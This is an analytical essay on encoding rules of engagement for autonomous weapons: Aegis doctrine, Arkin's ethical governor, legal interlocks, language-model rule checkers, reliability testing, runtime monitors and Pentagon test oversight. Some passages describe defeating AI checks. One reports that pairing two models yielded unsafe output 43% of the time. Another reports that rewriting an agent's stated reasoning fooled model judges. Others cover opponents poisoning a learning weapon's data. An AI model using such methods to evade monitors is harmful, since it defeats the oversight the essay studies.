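Software sometimes lacks the data to evaluate a rule. If the radar can't measure an aircraft's altitude, the condition "below 15,000 feet" is neither true nor false. The programmer must decide beforehand whether a missing value counts for or against firing. Otherwise, the programming language's default handling of missing values may determine the result.

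### Conditions that crews set in advance

Aegis crews already store conditions for engaging a track as "doctrine statements", and the captain decides which ones to activate. Scharre's *Army of None* describes four settings for what happens when a track matches an active statement. In Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, the ship fires unless somebody stops it. No missile can launch in any setting until someone turns a physical key, the Fire Inhibit Switch.

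Navies have used this approach for decades, so it is much better tested than the designs researchers have proposed since. But public accounts don't include the thresholds or how often a statement has matched the wrong aircraft.

Britain described a similar principle in a 2018 paper on human control of weapons. According to C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication, people set the firing conditions beforehand for guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, because nobody could approve each shot in time. It called this "human-in-the-code" control. The person's judgement then depends on predicting what the gun will encounter, which is fairly easy for mortar shells and harder for aircraft.

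Limits on place, time and target type are the easiest conditions to code, and they help even if the software gets no better at recognising attackers. If 240 harmless aircraft passed near a ship each day, spread evenly across the day and the sky, and the software misidentified 1% of them, it would fire on an average of 2.4 a day if left in automatic mode. If the crew used automatic mode for only half an hour, about five would pass in that time. If the software could also fire into only a quarter of the surrounding sky, it would have to judge about 1.25 of them, and the expected number of wrong shots would fall to 0.0125.

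The drawback of these limits is that an attacker may come at another time or from another direction. The limits also depend on data that an enemy can falsify. A drone that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside its permitted area can leave it without detecting the error if an enemy feeds it a false position.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" was meant to check each shot against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. His 2007 design report described its first steps as "very preliminary" (quoted in Schneier, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, 2008). Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech then built a prototype with US Army funding. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) says that researchers generally credit it as the first working program for explicit ethical reasoning by a machine.

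The governor sits between a robot's ordinary control software and its weapons:

1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor data and mission details into statements such as "target is inside the kill zone" or "target is near a cultural landmark". A target's identification must reach a level of certainty set for the mission.
3. It checks these statements against every active prohibition, and blocks the attack if it would break even one.
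4. It looks for a rule that obliges the robot to attack. If there isn't one, the robot holds fire.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians and buildings.

The team demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. The aircraft's control software tried to attack every enemy it recognised. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted kill zone, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings, but it allowed the aircraft to drop a bomb that might kill the people in the taxi.

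The decision to risk those people depended on how the researchers rated the target's military necessity. They entered 2 out of 5, which allowed a "low" level of harm to civilians. A rating of 1 would have allowed none, so the governor would have rejected the bomb and tried a smaller weapon. The researchers described their values as hypothetical. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) concludes that no known governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Arkin's prototype didn't really attempt this, because people had already decided how much harm each level of necessity could justify.

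The demonstrations also didn't test recognition. The simulator supplied the identities of the soldiers, convoy and buildings, and the researchers said that accurate identification was a major assumption of their work. The demonstrations showed that the governor could apply rules to correct inputs, which is useful but doesn't address the errors on Vincennes or in the Patriot battery.

When rules conflict, the governor applies the prohibition. The ship in the earlier example, which may not fire towards a neighbour's coast, could not do so even in self-defence unless somebody had written an exception into the ban. An operator could switch the ban off, but might have only seconds to do so.

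Arkin told Hyman, a technology journalist, that he didn't know whether the Pentagon would use the governor, because researchers usually hand in a project and get little or no feedback. In 2017 he and a colleague adapted the design to monitor conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers.

### Obligations, permissions and exceptions

Logicians have a notation for rules of this kind, called deontic logic. If O(a) means that action a is obligatory, then forbidding a means requiring that it not happen, and in the simplest version a is permitted if nothing forbids it:

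F(a) = O(not a)

P(a) = not O(not a)

The second definition, which is the standard one, matches the American default of permitting whatever no rule restricts. The Sanremo Handbook uses the opposite default, so a programmer who applied this definition to a force that follows the handbook would give that force permissions nobody had approved.

Conflicting rules are a worse problem. If one rule requires a ship to fire and another forbids it, the two contradict each other, and in ordinary logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Nallur reports that in an early attempt to build a governor from formal logic, even simple contradictions made it hard to guarantee what the system would do.

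Programmers can avoid contradictions by ranking the rules or by writing exceptions in a fixed order. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses rules that have a trigger, a response and a series of exceptions, of which the last one that applies takes priority. An air-defence rule in that style might read:

*When an unidentified aircraft comes within 20 miles, warn it, unless it is sending a distress signal, in which case hold fire and offer help, unless it has launched a weapon, in which case engage it.*

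If an aircraft sends a distress signal and then launches a missile, the ship fires. If the drafter had reversed the order of the exceptions for distress signals and missile launches, the ship would hold fire and offer help to its attacker. Lawyers reading the rule might not notice the difference, so they need to see both the text and what the software would do in each case.

This kind of logic can represent real law. In 1986 Sergot and Kowalski coded the British Nationality Act as a logic program, including its layers of exceptions. Rules of engagement are harder to apply because they can depend on what an approaching pilot intends, and there is no record of that as there usually is of a person's date and place of birth.

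### Rules of engagement as legal instruments

A newer proposal would turn the rules into legal documents that software can partly execute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" (AULA), designed mainly for companies whose AI agents deal with each other. An independent registry would link every AI system to a legally responsible person or organisation. The system's instructions would be "smart legal instruments", ordinary legal text that can have programmable clauses attached. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock would check these clauses and allow the act, deny it or refer it to a named person.

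For a military system, the instruments would contain the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan. Some kinds of engagement could require separate approval from several officers. If a drone lost contact with its base, it would be authorized to act only within the limits on area, time and target type that it had received before launch.

Blycha and colleagues leave vague words in the legal text and attach a clause that tells the software what to do. For example, the text could say "imminent" while the clause told the software to use 20 miles. The software would follow the clause, and a court would normally rely on the text in a later dispute. They argue that the usual objection, that nobody can write "reasonable" as code, applies only to systems in which the code must carry the full meaning. This is a good answer for contracts, because a court can award compensation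 later. It is much less useful for rules of engagement, because a court cannot undo the shooting down of an airliner.

The drafters could also appoint a person or an AI model to judge each act against the legal text before it happens. But the ship would need that judgement within the ninety seconds or so before a missile arrives. Blycha and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't stop a person from approving something without evaluating it.

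AULA would be most useful for tracking which rules applied and who approved them. The record of each decision would show which version of the rules was used, so investigators could tell whether a ship had missed an update. Allied systems would carry an agreed version of one another's national restrictions, so governments would have to settle any differences over what "imminent" means beforehand.

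The interlock would be less effective against wrong inputs. It would reject data whose source or integrity it couldn't verify, which should stop some forgeries. But the misleading Mode II reply on the Vincennes came through the ship's own equipment, so it would presumably have passed.

AULA is still a proposal. Its military example is a fictional rescue drone flying in the mountains, with four clauses on a chip in the drone and two on a remote system. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They are running simulations to compare the harm done by AI agents with and without AULA, but have not yet reported results. They also warn that badly drafted instruments could do more harm than they prevent.

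### Language models that interpret the rules

Instead of coding every rule, a developer could give a language model the written rules to apply. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) does this for a checkpoint. Its system looks up rules in a stored set that includes ten rules of engagement, and a second model, JudgeLLM, checks the decisions against them.

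Six of the ten rules have "critical" priority and four have "high". The model may not use violent force unless "hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", and it must try to calm the situation first. If intent is ambiguous, it should always wait and keep monitoring defensively.

None of the ten rules expressly allows immediate force in self-defence. This might be sensible for a robot with a camera, but it is dangerous for soldiers, because a truck 60 metres away moving at 20 metres per second reaches the checkpoint in three seconds. The sensors can measure the truck's speed, but the model still has to infer the driver's intent. Putting the rule in plain English makes it easier to write but doesn't make "confirmed" any more precise.

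A second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both are given the same wrong radar label, they may well agree, much as operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre did in 2003.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes "behavioral contracts" that require an agent to follow a rule with at least a stated probability. An agent that complied 99.9% of the time would still break the rule about ten times in 10,000 decisions. The paper also describes separate checkers that block a forbidden action before a model's output becomes a command. The checkers suit rules with definite limits, such as a ban on firing outside a given area, but not rules about intent.

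Using language models before a mission would be safer. A model could propose coded clauses and explain how each would apply in difficult cases, and lawyers and officers could then correct them. Simple software would execute only the approved version. AULA includes a drafting tool that proposes clauses for people to approve.

A model could also work during a mission with authority only to stop a shot or refer it to a person. It would then be unable to start an attack, but if it stopped too many shots, it could leave a ship as exposed as Stark was. AULA similarly lets components that learn from people's past decisions narrow an agent's authority but never widen it.

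### Does undecidability rule out compliance?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that no computer can always make the right moral choice, even with complete information. They base this on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will stop or run forever.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on a given input. If one could, a programmer could use it to build a contrary program that takes another program's code, determines whether that program stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, the contrary program would stop if it ran forever and run forever if it stopped. That is impossible, so a program that solves the halting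 problem can't exist.

In one military example, terrorists have sabotaged the software of self-driving cars. Armed drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code and must use deadly force only if the code is malicious. A saboteur could write code that takes an input of length n, runs some other program for n steps and crashes the car if that program stops within those steps. Each run is short, but determining whether any input could cause a crash requires determining whether the other program ever stops, which no method can do for every program.

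The proof is sound, but it leaves open whether a weapon can follow its rules of engagement. Englert and colleagues concede that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and that software can solve the problem for some programs. They make no claim about whether a human inspector would do better. Software that decides whether a ship should fire on an aircraft doesn't usually have to predict the behaviour of any program an enemy might write.

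By comparison, the five-condition rule is easy to check. Its conditions can be true or false in 32 combinations, only one of which leads to a shot. Even with 2,000 possible ranges, 1,000 speeds, 600 altitudes and a yes or no for each of the other two conditions, there are only 4.8 billion cases, and an ordinary computer could check them all in minutes.

The sabotage example also depends on inputs of unlimited length. If engineers cap the length, there are only finitely many inputs. Each run is guaranteed to end, so an inspector could in principle try them all, and the undecidability result no longer applies. In practice, there are soon too many inputs to check, since a 300-bit message has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

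Engineers can also accept only programs that are easy to verify. This excludes some good software, but a navy doesn't need to approve every safe program. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers supply a proof that a computer can check, although they would prefer that nobody built these weapons. A year later, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applied formal verification to a robot's ethical choices.

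Another of Englert and colleagues' examples is closer to the accidents at sea. A guard sees a saboteur pulling a lever to send a runaway trolley towards some workers, and shoots her. The switch has rusted and won't move, so the shot is unnecessary, but the guard doesn't know that. A person and a robot would both make this mistake, because neither would know about the rust. Similarly, even if engineers proved that a ship's software applied its five conditions perfectly, it would still fire on the airliner with the broken transponder.

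## How far testing and proof can justify trust

A navy that calls its air-defence software "trusted" may mean that the software does what its specification says, that the specification expresses the rules the government approved, or that crews rely on the software only as far as is justified. One of these can be true while the others are false. The Patriot software that labelled a British Tornado jet as a missile in 2003 apparently worked as specified, but its criteria were far broader than commanders wanted, and the crew trusted the label more than they should have.

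If a programmer misread the rules when writing the specification, the software will still pass its tests, because the testers check it against that specification. To catch the error, lawyers and officers have to decide what should happen in a set of difficult cases before they see what the software does. Testers also have to study crews, not just the software, to find out whether crews trust it too much. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) likewise lists good engineering practice and compliance with US military policy as separate requirements for the Pentagon's AI systems.

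### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose the navy wants fewer than one wrong engagement for every 100,000 harmless aircraft. Let p be the chance that the software fires on any one of them. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a wrong shot is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

With p at one in 100,000, the navy needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. The formula also gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a poor approximation for very small samples. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let AI agents act without approval, calculates that ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%.

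The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). This is not the same as a 95% chance that the weapon is safe.

A single wrong shot during the trials would raise the number of trials needed from 300,000 to about 474,000. Even software ten times safer than the navy requires would have a 26% chance of firing wrongly at least once in 300,000 trials. A test range running ten live trials a day would need 82 years to complete 300,000, while a simulator running one a second would need three and a half days.

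War doesn't supply enough trials either. Even if Patriot had shot down no friendly aircraft in the 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq, that record would have shown only that the underlying rate of such shootdowns was probably below one in 13,700 sorties.

A failure rate of one in 100,000 may still lead to wrong engagements across a fleet. If twenty ships each followed 10,000 harmless aircraft, the expected number of wrong engagements would be two, and the chance of at least one would be 86%. The risk also depends on whether the rate applies to each aircraft or to each decision. Software that reassesses an aircraft every four seconds makes 150 decisions about it in ten minutes. If each decision carried an independent one-in-100,000 risk, the risk to that aircraft would be about one in 670. A contract that sets a failure rate should therefore specify which it means.

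Civil aviation faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. Extrapolating from that, Butler and Finelli estimated that the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take 340,000 years to appear.

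The navy's target of one in 100,000 is far looser, so testing for it may be feasible. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" reliability, and a simulator could run the 300,000 trials this target needs. It is harder to show that those trials resemble a war.

### Why combat breaks the assumptions

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and each has the same chance of failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) assumes equal probability as a simple and convenient approach. Simulated trials can easily break both conditions. If engineers run 300 scenarios 1,000 times each, and the software always reacts to a scenario in the same way, they have 300 independent trials, not 300,000. The upper bound on the chance of failure is then 1%, a thousand times higher than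 the navy wanted.

Conditions also change between the trials and the war. Suppose 1% of the aircraft near a ship in wartime are of a kind the testers never tried, such as damaged friendly jets with dead radios, and the software fires on half of them. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, or 500 times the 0.001% limit, no matter how many trials the navy ran without a failure.

Random testing can understate the risk when an opponent is looking for failures. Suppose a decoy can fly a million different paths, ten of which cause the navy's software to fire on a nearby airliner. Random trials would put the failure rate at one in 100,000. A state that wanted to embarrass the navy would need to find only one of those ten paths, and could then use it every time. The failure rate against that opponent depends on how well it searches, which the navy can't measure on its own test range.

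A navy cannot test its software against a rival's, as Scharre pointed out. It can build a model of the rival's software from intelligence, but tests against that model are only as good as the guesses behind it. R, the average number of further engagements that each engagement provokes, depends on both sides' systems, so a navy cannot establish it by testing only its own, however many trials it runs. Even systems on the same side can be hard to combine. CNAS pointed out in *Lessons in Learning* (2025) that pilots can coordinate through intuition, training and conversation, while engineers must program autonomous systems from different companies in advance to work together.

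### Simulation, live trials and red teams

Simulation makes it practical to test rare and dangerous cases, but it leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. A simulator built before July 1988 could have flown thousands of airliners past Vincennes without reproducing the accident, unless its designers had included the misplaced range gate, the military transponder at the airfield and the unusual weather.

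Testers need a way to decide when they have run enough cases. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three measures: the estimated probability of failure, how much of the range of possible disturbances the tests have covered, and how many of the system's reachable states they have covered. All three depend on the simulator, so tests can reach full coverage even when the simulator leaves out something that could cause a failure, such as a signal from a parked aircraft's transponder.

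Live trials use real sensors, crews and weather, and they reveal problems that nobody put into a simulator, as two US Navy tests did in the summer of 2025. Reuters reported that an autonomous boat stalled during a July test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

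A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. Reuters obtained and checked videos of the collision, but the explanation for the accidents rests on one anonymous source. Reuters also doesn't say how many hours the boats had run without trouble, so we can't calculate a failure rate. If the source is right, the fault lay partly in how the systems communicated, and tests of each system alone could easily have missed it.

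Nobody was testing whether the boats would fire. Live trials of that decision are limited because ranges keep airliners and fishing boats away for safety, and these are the craft a weapon must not attack. Testers can send in drones that imitate an airliner, but the trial then covers only the behaviour they chose to imitate.

In adversarial testing, a "red team" plays the opponent and searches for inputs that make the system fail. This finds faults much faster than random trials do. But because the team picks its cases, its success rate is a poor estimate of how often the weapon would fail in ordinary use. If a red team finds nothing after a month, the system may be robust, or the team may have lacked time or imagination.

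### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so it doesn't require 300,000 trials. Engineers could prove, for instance, that the five-condition rule in the last section never fires on an aircraft whose recorded reply is a civil code. The proof would not establish whether the ship recorded the reply correctly.

Engineers can prove that a weapon's firing logic follows its rules, but they can't prove in the same way that its classifier never mistakes a Tornado jet for a missile. Such a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has a formula for how a Tornado's radar echo looks from every angle in every kind of weather. If a ship's classifier mislabels one harmless aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, and the proven logic fires on everything labelled a missile, the ship will fire on one harmless aircraft in 1,000 even though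 the logic is working as specified.

Proofs are more useful for limits that don't depend on what the object is. Engineers might prove that the ship never fires outside a set arc or after a permission has expired, and never fires more than two missiles without asking a person. These limits would not have saved the Tornado, but they could stop a system from repeating a mistake many times. They work only if the clock and the navigation data are right.

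Engineers also have to plan for the proof from the start. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, warn that formal proof is practical only if the system is designed to suit it, and that reliability analysis requires a system with few interacting parts. A navy that asks for a proof only after buying a complex system will probably not get one.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that checks each proposed action against fixed limits and blocks violations. Engineers then need to prove only the monitor correct, not the complicated software it checks.

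A monitor can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 30,000 clean trials show that the main software proposes a wrong shot less than once in 10,000 times. Engineers then feed the monitor 30 wrong proposals and it blocks all of them, which puts its miss rate below about 10%. Multiplying the two bounds gives a limit of one wrong shot in 100,000, with about a tenth of the trials needed to show this without a monitor. The combined confidence is lower, at about 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

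The 30 wrong proposals are the weak point. Real ones are too rare to collect, so engineers have to invent them, and a monitor that catches the invented mistakes may still miss the main software's real ones. A monitor that takes its labels from the same classifier as the main software would have let the Patriot battery fire on the Tornado. Butler and Finelli criticise a similar assumption in aviation, where engineers hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. They argue that experiments can't confirm this at the very low failure rates that aircraft need.

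A monitor with overly tight limits could also leave a ship as exposed as Stark was, so engineers need to measure both how often it blocks shots at real attackers and how often it allows shots it should block.

### Staged deployment

A navy can also test the software at sea before giving it any authority. In this arrangement, called shadow mode, the crew makes the decisions while the software records what it would have done. Thirty patrols that each tracked 10,000 aircraft would provide 300,000 cases with real sensors and real airliners. The navy could then let the software make recommendations, and later let it fire by itself within a narrow arc for a few minutes at a time.

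This is probably the best evidence a navy can get about wrong shots in peacetime. But many of the cases would be the same daily flights, so they would count for fewer than 300,000 independent trials. Almost none would involve an attacker, and none would show how the software behaves once fighting starts and pilots fly differently.

A clean record can also mislead when people have been approving the software's recommendations. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that such a record measures the failure rate with a reviewer present, whereas the operator needs to know the rate without one. The reviewer may have been quietly steering the system away from difficult cases. Shadow mode avoids part of this problem because the software has to give an answer on every aircraft, including those the crew would never have asked about.

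### Testing AI agents for command and control

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which Ulysse Richard and five colleagues published that August, asks how much such a promise can mean. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them:

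- Testers can bound what the system might do.
- They can specify its inputs in advance.
- They know which other systems it will connect to.
- Repeated trials behave like independent draws from a stable process.
- Test results stay valid until somebody changes the system.
- The objective stays fixed.
- Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole.
- A person can supervise the system and step in.

Agents weaken all eight, because they choose their own sources and tools, remember earlier work and pass tasks to other agents. In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes two unit transfers. The first moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The second removes the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. In a common testing method, testers group similar actions and sample one from each group. They would class both transfers as "unit reassignments", might test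 only the harmless one and would then conclude that the agent handles reassignments well.

Agents that are safe individually can become unsafe when combined. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two AI models together, though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. Improvements in coordination are also difficult to measure. Richard and colleagues report that in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the claimed improvement was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

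The paper recommends replacing a broad claim, such as "this system is safe for planning", with narrower ones that evidence could support. One of these involves executable constraints, the checkers from the last section, which monitor agents at run time and can enforce rules such as which kinds of action need prior authorisation. In a two-stage version, engineers verify the policy before deployment, so the checker only has to compare each action with it at run time. Richard and colleagues consider mission goals in ordinary language too vague for such a proof.

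The probabilistic "behavioral contracts" in the same paper are more realistic than a promise of perfect compliance, but somebody still has to establish the compliance rate. By the rule of three, showing 99.9% compliance with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a violation. Even at that rate, a task with 20 independent steps would comply from start to finish only about 98% of the time. An agent's steps aren't independent, since each one affects the next, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

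Some testers use a second language model to judge whether an agent behaved properly. According to the paper, these judges also need to be tested. In one study, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the rate at which judges wrongly passed or flagged its behaviour rose by as much as 90%.

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They used public documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and inferred the problems from how agents work, without running operational tests. Many of the remedies they discuss come from recent preprints, and nobody has tried them in a headquarters. They also left out simple rule-based systems, so their criticism applies to the newer systems that give an Aegis ship's commanders options, but not to the ship's stored conditions. The newer systems can also lead to a mistaken attack,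 as the false report about the Chinese ship nearly did.

### Weapons that change after certification

Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop, but a continual-learning system keeps updating itself in service. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by Ayeza Areej, points out that a certificate describes a system at one time and under stated conditions, so it means less as the system keeps learning. If a weapon updated itself every week, the navy would need another 300,000 clean trials each week, about 30 a minute, to keep its original claim.

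Learning in service also lets an opponent train the weapon. Areej mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort the data the weapon learns from. A rival could fly fighters past a ship on the same harmless route for months, until the software learns that aircraft on that route are safe. A bored crew might reach the same conclusion, but a software update could spread it to every ship in the fleet.

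Areej says the autonomous drones reported in Ukraine in 2026 did not adapt to battlefield data, so this danger remains a forecast. A milder form of it already applies to agents with memory. In another of Richard and colleagues' examples, an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The picture mixes the agent's guesses with real observations, and the agent's behaviour changes as the guesses build up. The software version stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to retest the agent.

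Engineers have several partial remedies. They can freeze the part of the system that acts and let only other parts learn. They can also keep a frozen copy of the certified system, feed it a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the system in service. Richard and colleagues also suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and naming someone responsible for any remaining uncertainty. The simplest choice for a weapon that can fire by itself is to freeze it between tested updates, though an enemy may then exploit a known weakness until the next update.

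### The Pentagon's test office

Developers and armed services usually want a new weapon to succeed, so an independent tester is useful. Congress created one, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after failures that included the Sergeant York air-defence gun, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) adds that he expected to save $300 million a year. In Air & Space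 Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing an independent check. POGO, a watchdog group, counted 99 programmes that the office then dropped from its oversight list.

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left too few people to oversee the 173 programmes on the 2025 list. Even if every civilian on the staff oversaw programmes and none did administrative work, each would have nearly six. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they didn't know. They also said that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support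 contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

The staff also worried that the services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. In 2024 the office had received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

None of this shows that a particular weapon is unsafe. Much of the evidence comes from staff who have an interest in keeping their office large, and the services also run their own tests. But AI testing was weak before the cuts. In 2023 the National Academies concluded that the US Air Force could not yet incorporate AI successfully and needed to get better at testing it. Losing specialists makes that improvement harder, because a tester who knows missiles but not AI may not notice that 300,000 simulated trials came from only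 300 scenarios.

### The case for approving counter-drone weapons faster

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that stop drones. As ExecutiveGov describes it, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The services must accept one another's test results, and may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. If testing suggests a low or manageable risk, officials will grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use these weapons.

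A corrected copy of the guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and send it to the counter-drone task force. The corrections mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews. Hegseth argues that drones are already flying over American bases in growing numbers, and that "self-imposed restrictions" should not hold up protection against them.

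Delaying a defensive system can leave people exposed to attacks it would have stopped. Suppose a base has a 2% chance each month of a damaging drone attack, and a new system would stop half of them. Six more months of testing would mean about a 6% chance of an attack the system could have prevented. Testers who count only the harm from a bad weapon will test for too long. A small drone has nobody on board, so shooting down the wrong one is much less serious than shooting down an airliner. Repeating another service's test under the same conditions usually adds little evidence.

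Officials could misjudge what counts as the same use. The same hardware, used against the same target, might work well at a desert base but fail near an airport, where far more of the objects in the sky are harmless. A busy official may also find it safer to approve than to refuse, because any refusal needs a signed explanation and ExecutiveGov's account mentions no such requirement for an approval. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that forces which rush systems out to beat China will discover the systems' faults in battle, where the adversary's choices also affect the outcome.

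Interim approvals could improve the evidence if units had to report every false alarm and near miss, because early use would then serve as the staged deployment that testers want. Involving testers earlier would also save time. In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended including them in purchasing plans from the start and testing repeatedly with digital twins, which are computer models of the real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

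### Measuring how far operators trust the machine

Operators' trust is well calibrated if they follow the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Richard and colleagues explain that the rate at which crews approve its recommendations is a misleading measure of calibration, because it rises when approving becomes a habit as well as when the system improves.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and two crews each reject 20. One crew rejects exactly the wrong ones, while the other rejects 20 at random and on average catches fewer than one mistake. Both crews approve 98% of the recommendations. To tell them apart, the navy has to know which recommendations were wrong and count acceptances of good and bad recommendations separately, as researchers did in the experiments with West Point cadets.

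Real mistakes are rare, so trainers have to plant errors in drills. The rule of three applies to people as well, so a crew that catches all of 30 planted errors has shown only that it probably misses fewer than one in ten. Even that may overstate the crew's reliability, because people who expect planted errors watch more closely than they would late in a long, quiet patrol. Unannounced drills at sea would be a fairer test, provided that no crew could actually fire.

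Better displays help only somewhat. Richard and colleagues review research suggesting that showing operators more of what a system is doing tends to improve their awareness but can also add to their workload. Explanations sometimes make people rely on a machine more than they should, because a wrong answer seems more plausible when it comes with a reason. The time available to intervene is consistently one of the best predictors of whether a supervisor takes over successfully, and it often matters more than experience.

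Crews also need to know how often an alarm is right, which is more relevant when one sounds than the share of attackers their software detects. In the earlier peacetime example, only 9% of alarms were right. Any such estimate would be rough, and somebody would have to update it as a crisis developed. But with it, the Patriot crews of 2003 would have known that an alarm in a sky full of friendly aircraft was a reason to check.

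## National directives and agreements between states

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The version in force since January 2023 doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot. American diplomats have explained that the level varies with the weapon and the mission, and that a commander can exercise judgement over how, when and where to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. A captain who studies the stored conditions and then switches the ship to automatic mode may therefore have met the requirement hours before an airliner appears.

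### Senior review and unintended engagements

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. Senior officials must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement and that there are plans for realistic testing. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

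The directive's most demanding check doesn't apply to some weapons that people supervise, including those that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. Phalanx guns fit this description, as does Aegis when it protects its own ship. These systems still need testing and legal review, and forces have decades of experience with them. But ships and batteries of this kind have also shot down friendly aircraft, so the exemption covers some of the weapons with the worst known accidents.

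The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could cause one. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not pick new targets.

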